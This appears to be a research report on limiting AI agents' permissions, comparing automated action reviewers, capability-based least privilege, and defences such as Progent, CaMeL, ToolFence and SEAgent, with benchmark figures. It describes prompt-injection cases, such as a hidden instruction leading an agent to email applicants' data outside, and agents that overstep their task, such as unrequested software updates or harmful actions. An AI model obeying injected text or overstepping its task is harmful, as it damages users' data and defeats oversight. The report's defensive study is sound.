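*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, so they needed no reviewer, human or automated. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. In four of those seven cases, the agent found a safer way to continue, so Codex stopped to ask the user three times instead of 720.

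In tests, OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overeager behaviour. Anthropic's March test implied a rate of 83%, but it used real actions, so the two figures don't show which reviewer is better. OpenAI's reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. Trębacz and colleagues use this figure to measure how rarely the reviewer gets in the way. It is a weak measure of whether the approvals were right, because they also say that users approve commands without fully understanding them.

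### The argument over automated approval

The best argument for automated approval is that software doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's August experiment, the classifier blocked the same share of dangerous commands however long the session had lasted, whereas the human testers' share changed. Many people also turn prompts off, and for them an automated reviewer that misses one dangerous action in six is a large improvement over no approval at all.

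In May and June 2026, Anthropic also examined sessions from real use that its safety system had flagged, and had a model grade the harm. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting records from a live database.

These figures come from people who chose their own mode, so differences in their tasks may explain part of the gap. Vorwerck quotes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks each action by hand on live systems. If many people do this, sessions with manual approval will contain more serious harm partly because more is at stake in them. An experiment that assigned the mode at random would remove this problem.

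#### Shared blind spots

The agent and its reviewer usually come from the same company and may make the same mistakes. Vaughan (2026) points out that Codex's reviewer belongs to the same model family as the agent, and cites code review data in which tools from the same product made fewer comments than tools from different ones. However, fewer comments does not necessarily mean more missed faults, and reviewing code is a different job from approving commands. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) used Claude models to grade reviews by other Claude models, and acknowledges the related problem that such graders can favour output like their own.

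Anthropic replies that its classifier never reads the agent's justifications. OpenAI replies that the main agent is under pressure to finish the task, while the reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. These are good reasons to separate the roles, but separating them does not remove errors that both models learned in training. The classifier's tendency to accept vague remarks as consent may be one such error. Someone could test this by giving a set of missed actions to reviewers from several companies and checking whether they miss different ones.

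#### Who is responsible?

When a person approves a command, at least someone has agreed to it. In auto mode, a classifier can approve the command instead. The user chose that mode or left it on by default, Anthropic wrote most of the classifier's rules, and an administrator may have changed some of them. If the classifier lets an agent install something harmful, none of the three has agreed to that installation. Anyone reporting such an incident should therefore state whether a person or the classifier approved each step.

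The developers leave the responsibility with the user. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Kunsman agrees, and told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens". But people who never see the individual actions can exercise that responsibility only by setting limits beforehand or checking the results. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, use their settings to forbid the most dangerous commands. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

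#### False confidence

Willison wrote in March that he was unconvinced by AI-based protections against malicious instructions because their results are not fully predictable. He pointed out that auto mode's defaults would let an agent install a package listed in the project even if someone had tampered with the latest version, as had happened to the LiteLLM package that morning. He wanted a robust sandbox by default. His objection also applies to ordinary mistakes, since users cannot tell from a low miss rate which actions the classifier will miss.

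Cat Wu of Anthropic told Willison in a public interview that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Anthropic's engineers are more cautious, writing in the company's article on containment that any defence based on probabilities will miss something, and that auto mode is a layer inside a sandbox, not a replacement for it. Yet Claude Code now starts in auto mode with the sandbox off, so the default setup lacks the outer layer these engineers recommend. When OpenAI's own staff use Codex, the company requires the sandbox and also turns on the automated reviewer.

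Auto mode also changes how people work. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default, and a Nuro engineer described running three or four sessions at once. If people run more agents for longer, more harmful actions could get through even if the classifier catches a larger share of them. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep going without asking clarifying questions, although agents in Zhang and colleagues' tests overstepped less often when they consulted the user.

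## What would permissions limited to one task look like?

Auto mode's classifier reviews the actions of an agent that already has most of its user's access. The alternative is to start the agent with almost no access, grant it what the task requires, and revoke that when the task ends. Computer scientists worked out most of the theory between 1966 and 1988, for programs much more predictable than agents.

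### Rights that a program holds

*Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn, 1966) describes a computer on which every running computation has a list of capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token that names one resource, such as a file, and specifies what its holder may do with it, for example read it but not change it. The operating system keeps the list, and a program refers to an entry by its position, as in a request to read the file in entry 3. The program therefore has no way to request a file that isn't on its list.

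On Unix, by contrast, a program can try to open any file by name, and its rights come from the account it runs under, whatever its task. Security researchers call this ambient authority. Unix does have something close to a capability. A program that opens a file receives a numbered handle, which it can pass to a second program. The second program can then use the file even if it could not have opened the file itself.

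Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the principle of least privilege its standard form in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They wanted it to limit the damage from accidents and errors as well as attacks, which suits agents well. They also noted that capabilities are harder to revoke than entries on a file's list of permitted users. The file's owner can read the list and remove a name, but programs pass on copies of a capability, which are hard to find again. Making every capability expire when the task ends avoids much of this problem, since nobody has to track down the copies.

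Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the best-known argument for capabilities. A compiler at the company Tymshare had the right to write to a system folder, where it recorded usage statistics. The same folder held the billing records. A user gave the compiler the name of the billing file as the destination for its debugging output. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records. The compiler had authority from two sources and no way to indicate which one it was using. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the user had none for the billing file.

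An agent is in the compiler's position much of the time, because it acts with its user's authority on names and addresses that it finds in emails and web pages. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with several agents that exchange messages. A third-party search agent with hidden instructions from its maker asked a smart-lock agent to open the front door. The search agent had no access to the lock, but the lock agent did, and it opened the door.

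Few people would write lists of capabilities by hand. In *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), Franziska Roesner and colleagues proposed deriving permissions from things people do anyway. Someone who picks a file in an Open dialog has shown which program should get which file, so a permission prompt would add nothing. The dialog has to belong to the operating system, and the program should receive only the chosen file. For other resources, Roesner and colleagues proposed buttons that the operating system draws inside an application's window. Pressing the camera button takes the picture and gives the application access to the camera.

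Attaching a file to a request could work the same way for an agent, but it covers only what the user thinks to attach. An agent that operates the mouse could also pick files or press the camera button itself, so the operating system would have to distinguish the user's clicks from the agent's.

### One task under three sets of rights

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise this month's invoices and email the total to the bookkeeper. The invoices are fourteen PDF files in a folder inside Documents. The agent's rights depend on how the computer assigns them:

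| | User account | Per-app permissions | Capabilities for this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files the agent can read | All of the user's files | Everything in Documents | The fourteen invoices |
| Files it can change | All of the user's files | At least those in Documents | A temporary folder |
| Email | Whatever the user's stored logins allow | Any message to anyone, through the mail application | One message to the bookkeeper |
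| Other network access | Any address | Any address | None |
| Rights left after the task | All of them | All of them, until the user revokes them | None |

The first column shows the normal situation for a coding agent without a sandbox. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that helper agents inherit their parent's permissions and that access checks belong to individual tools, so a change that the file tool blocks can still happen through the shell. In the second column, Apple's new per-folder grants would narrow access from Documents to the invoice folder, but the agent could still read last year's invoices.

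Now suppose that four of the invoices are scans, and the agent wants to install a PDF tool that can extract text from images.

A package manager running under the user account can install the tool in the user's home folder without a prompt. The tool and its installation scripts then run with all of the user's rights, and the tool stays on the computer afterwards.

Per-app permissions make little difference. The account still allows the installation, and macOS would normally attribute the tool's actions to the application that started it. The tool therefore gets the agent's access to Documents and to the mail application, and no new dialog appears because the user has already approved both.

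If the agent has only the capabilities for its task, the installation fails at first because the agent has no right to download anything. The harness could offer a text-recognition tool that it already has, or ask the user to allow one download into the temporary folder. Either way, the tool receives only the four scans and a place to write the text. Even a malicious tool could not read the user's other files or contact anyone, and the harness deletes the tool at the end. The tool could still misread or falsify an amount, because capabilities restrict what a program can access but don't ensure that its output is correct.

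### How researchers would narrow an agent's rights

Most research proposals for agents put such limits in or around the harness, which checks each tool call, and leave the operating system unchanged. They differ mainly in who decides which permissions a task needs and when they decide.

#### Rules for each request

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a policy from the user's request. The policy lists the tools the agent may use and the arguments each tool may take. For the invoices, it might allow the agent to read from one folder and to send mail only to the bookkeeper. A separate program between the agent and its tools checks every call against these rules and blocks any call that matches none of them. Because the program uses fixed logic, an email that persuades the agent to do something else has no effect on it.

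An agent often learns what a task requires only after starting it. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice emailed. The initial policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent mail and posting the summary to Slack, so the agent needs more tools. But one of the recent emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox, which also looks like a reason to give the agent another tool.

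Progent therefore separates changes that add rights from changes that do not. Let *A(P)* be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A model can propose a new policy *P′* at any time, and it takes effect automatically only if

*A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*

meaning that *P′* allows nothing that *P* refused. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, makes the comparison. Any other change needs approval, from a person or from a rule set in advance. Between approvals the set of permitted calls can only shrink, which Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

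*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) comes closer to the capabilities of 1966. A model turns the request into a set of capabilities, each of which specifies a tool, the kind of effect it may have, where each sensitive argument must come from, and how many times the agent may use it. For example, a request to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill lets the agent make that payment once. The agent cannot use the same tool to send $100 to another account or to pay the bill twice. These rights do not carry over to the next task.

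#### A plan written before the agent reads anything

Google DeepMind's CaMeL uses two language models, as described in *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which extends it. The first receives the user's request but none of the documents, and writes a short program, for example to find invoices, extract the amounts, add them up and send the total. The second reads the invoices but has no tools, so it can only return values to the program. Instructions hidden in an invoice might therefore change an amount but cannot add a step to the program.

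CaMeL's interpreter runs this program and labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but they describe data, not rights that the agent holds. A developer writes the security policies as Python functions. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the relevant function, which allows or denies the call based on its arguments and their labels.

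Fixing an agent's steps in advance does not protect the values used in those steps. Ji and colleagues had a homeowner ask a CaMeL agent to give a daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added text to the message with a different ID. CaMeL carried out the right steps but let the attacker in. A policy that rejected IDs from untrusted messages would have prevented this but also blocked the homeowner's legitimate request. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies other weaknesses in CaMeL's defences, including cases where the interpreter still treats a value as trusted even though untrusted data determined it.

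#### Labels and forbidden paths

Ji and colleagues proposed their own system, SEAgent, in January 2026. It is a form of mandatory access control, in which a central authority sets rules that the programs under them cannot change. SEAgent labels each tool by what it acts on, how sensitive its effects are, and whether its output is trustworthy. Agents and databases get simpler labels. The rules forbid certain paths between tools, agents and databases, such as any path by which information from an unvetted outside source leads to a sensitive change. Before each tool call, a separate program checks the rules against a graph of everything that has passed information to the agent so far.

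Ji and colleagues want developers or service providers to assign the labels. In their tests, a language model proposed the labels, people corrected them, and the researchers wrote the four rules.

By default, SEAgent allows actions that no rule covers, while Progent blocks them. SEAgent's default lets an agent handle unexpected needs better, but it is not least privilege, since an agent working on the invoices could also read the user's tax returns. Fixed rules can also be too strict. One of the four rules stops any flow of highly sensitive personal data to the email tool. If the tool that reads the invoices were labeled as a source of such data, the agent could not email the total, which is all the user wanted sent.

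#### Skills that declare what they need

Progent, CaMeL and SEAgent depend on somebody knowing what the agent's tools do. This is harder to know for skills from online marketplaces. The specification for skills requires a name and a description. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that the specification defines what an author may declare but does not require a harness to act on the declaration. One harness may therefore enforce a limit that another silently ignores.

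Phone applications used to request more permissions than they needed, but the phone stopped them from using any they had not requested. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) finds that a skill's permission field, by contrast, restricts nothing, so the skill can reach far more than it lists. The paper cites a survey of 1,218 skills in which 52 reached stored credentials.

*SkillGuard* (2026) proposes a manifest like Android's, in which a skill's author lists the capabilities it may require. The harness enforces the list while the skill runs, and a separate workspace policy supplies the defaults. Enforcement would make the declarations meaningful, but skill authors would have the same reason to ask for too much as Android developers had. Even an honest manifest covers everything a skill might do for any user. A skill for managing invoices may need permission to delete duplicates, but it doesn't need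 that permission to add up a total. *SkillScope* (2026) calls this excess permission task-conditioned over-privilege and judges a skill's behaviour against the current task.

### What the tests measured

Researchers have tested these systems mainly against prompt injection. AgentDojo, the most common benchmark, gives an agent ordinary tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work, and hides an attacker's instructions in the material the agent reads.

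| System | Who writes the policy | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the system | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A language model, from the request | 39.9% and 1.0% | About the same |
| ToolFence | A language model, from the request | 21.2% and 0% | 66.3% without, 64.3% with |
| CaMeL, as ToolFence's developers measured it | A developer | 21.2% and 0% | 66.3% without, 43.1% with |
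| SEAgent | Developers or service providers | 39.1% and 0% | 73.0% of tool calls correct without, 68.3% with (on another benchmark) |

The attack figures all come from AgentDojo, but the models and attacks differ, so only the ToolFence and CaMeL rows are directly comparable. However, both rows come from Li and colleagues, whose system, ToolFence, competes with CaMeL. They tested both systems with the Qwen3-max model and also report that tasks took about 13 times as long with CaMeL, compared with 1.6 times as long with ToolFence.

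A more independent test confirms that agents complete far fewer tasks with CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran teams of agents on industrial maintenance tasks, using five models. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They had set no security policies, so the drop comes from fixing the plan in advance. Policies that blocked some calls could only have made it larger.

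The security results are impressive, but AgentDojo's attacks are fairly short. On a benchmark of attacks that take many steps, 29.4% still succeeded against ToolFence, compared with 76.3% with no defence. Newer models also resist many attacks without added defences. None of the 949 attacks that Peters-Gill and colleagues tried worked on GPT-5.5, so their test could not show a benefit from CaMeL for that model.

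The bigger limitation is that most of the agents in this report were not under attack. Ji and colleagues assume that an agent escalates its privileges only when hostile input prompts it to. Helix is a counterexample, and so are the agents tested by Zhang and colleagues, which overstepped more often under ordinary pressure than under attack. Progent might well have stopped Helix, because it blocks any action the policy doesn't allow, whatever the agent's reason. But nobody has shown this, and a model writing the policy could have misread "continué" the same way Helix did.

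The tests also provide little evidence about reading private data or installing software. For AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues allowed all non-sensitive read-only tools from the start, so the benchmark mostly measured limits on actions. None of AgentDojo's four kinds of work involves installing a program. A rule about a tool is only as narrow as the tool. Permission to send one email to the bookkeeper is narrow, but permission to run a shell command covers almost everything the account can do, so a coding agent would still need a sandbox around its commands. Progent does not handle agents that work by looking at the screen and clicking, which is how ChatGPT and Muse operate many Mac applications.

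### When every step is allowed but the whole is not

Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation for agents by the task, not by the rights an agent was given. For a request *q*, let *T_q* be the smallest set of actions that fulfils it. An agent escalates its privileges if it takes any action *τ* such that

*τ ∉ T_q*

An action includes its arguments, so sending the right email to the wrong person exceeds the task's permissions. A message from one agent to another also counts as an action. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) had already treated escalation in agents as a breach of least privilege.

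This definition covers cases that a comparison of permission records would miss. Shlegeris's agent used only existing rights when it updated the desktop computer's software, but the update was not part of its task, which was to connect to the machine. Applied literally, though, the definition is too strict, because reading an invoice twice would count as an escalation. There may also be no single smallest set of permissions, since an agent could read the scans with either a new tool or a model that accepts images. And nobody has a list of the permissions a task needs when it begins. Ji and colleagues acknowledge this, and their system uses labels and rules instead.

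The definition also judges actions one at a time. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes attacks in which each action is authorized but the combination causes harm. These attacks directly challenge capabilities, which authorize individual uses of individual resources.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies two forms of the problem. In one, small disclosures add up. An agent working on a calendar task could share some details but had to keep the total below a limit. It exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although every action passed its own check. A guard that compared each action with the purpose of the task only reduced the failures to 20. A guard that kept a running total prevented all of them and blocked none of the legitimate runs. A capability with a limited number of uses, like ToolFence's,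 works on a similar principle, so this form seems manageable.

The other form is harder to detect. For example, the invoices for two months might add up to the same amount, but one month includes a bill from a clinic. The user has authorized the agent to tell the bookkeeper only the total. If the agent words its email differently in the month with the clinic bill, the wording reveals something about the bill, even though neither email looks wrong by itself.

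Pandey and colleagues state the rule that such an agent breaks. In simplified notation, let *D(t)* be the private information that the purpose of run *t* authorizes the agent to reveal, here the total. For any two runs *t* and *t′* with the same request,

*if D(t) = D(t′), then output(t) = output(t′)*

A single run can never break this rule, because there is nothing to compare it with. A monitor that looks at one run at a time must either flag some runs, all of which comply when taken alone, or flag none and miss every violation. So no such monitor, however intelligent, can catch these leaks without false alarms.

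One example is a scheduling assistant that offered a different free slot depending on why another slot was busy. Nine language models reviewed its actions one by one, in 30 trials each. Eight never objected. The other blocked something in three trials, and also in one trial of a harmless version. When the same models saw both runs side by side, eight caught the problem every time and Llama-4-Maverick caught it 17 times. Outside a laboratory, a reviewer would rarely have a second run to compare.

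The proof shows that a monitor can miss these leaks, but it doesn't show that agents often produce them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked nothing in 80 runs of a similar scheduling task.

#### Dividing the task

Giving one agent separate capabilities for the invoices and the email is therefore not enough, but dividing the task helps a great deal. One part could read the invoices and return a number, with no right to send anything. Another could write the email with access to the number and the bookkeeper's address but not to the invoices, so the clinic bill could not affect the wording. Pandey and colleagues mention this solution, which requires an extra run and loses any usefulness that the withheld information would have added.

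The parts still have to exchange information safely. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each with CaMeL's protection, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. Someone had hidden an instruction in the database. The coordinating agent copied the summary, including the hidden instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

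The remedy was to keep instructions and data in separate channels between agents, so that text from a database can never be delivered as an instruction. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no protection, 0.2% when each agent had CaMeL, and none with the separate channels. Averaged over the five models, the separation lowered the share of maintenance tasks completed by only a further 3.2 percentage points.

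Capabilities can limit what an agent can access and, if the task is divided well, much of what it can reveal. They can't ensure that the agent uses its rights well, so an agent with the right to send one email to the bookkeeper can still send the wrong total.

### When the task outgrows its permissions

The most practical objection is that nobody knows at the start what a task will need. Most of the failed tasks that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined failed for this reason, because CaMeL commits to a plan before it sees any data. In some cases, a helper agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and CaMeL continued with the original plan. An ordinary agent could have looked at the result and tried something else. CaMeL's plan for the invoices would fail in the same way at the first scan, unless the model had planned for scans.

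Progent and ToolFence avoid much of this drawback by letting permissions grow, so something has to decide when to expand them. A language model usually proposes the change, so the policy it writes may be the weak point. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises this objection to Progent, warning that hostile text in a tool's output could lead the model to loosen the limits, and that handwritten policies are error-prone too.

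Progent handles the first policy well, because the model that writes it receives only the user's request and the list of tools. With that policy and no updates, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 2.5%. For later changes, the solver can prove that a new policy adds rights, but it can't determine whether the task justifies them. It also doesn't check whether the first policy was too broad, which Shi and colleagues accept may happen when the request is vague.

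Somebody therefore has to approve the additions, which brings back the permission prompt. In Progent's tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of policy updates added rights. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many prompts a user would see in a day. Careless approval also did little harm in these tests. When Progent accepted every addition automatically, 1.0% of attacks succeeded, compared with none when a person reviewed each policy. The difference might be larger for users whose requests are vaguer than the benchmark's.

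ToolFence can send requests for missing capabilities to a second language model instead of the user. This removes the prompt but relies on a model's judgment, as auto mode does. SEAgent can ask the user, who can choose to always allow the same pattern. That choice creates a permanent exception, and someone who makes it regularly will slowly rebuild the standing permissions the system was meant to replace.

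The remaining prompts could at least be easier to answer. For the scanned invoices, the harness could ask whether the agent may download one named package, which could read only four files and would be deleted when the task ends. A user who clicks "allow" without reading that prompt risks an incorrect total, while doing the same with a request for Full Disk Access exposes nearly everything on the Mac.
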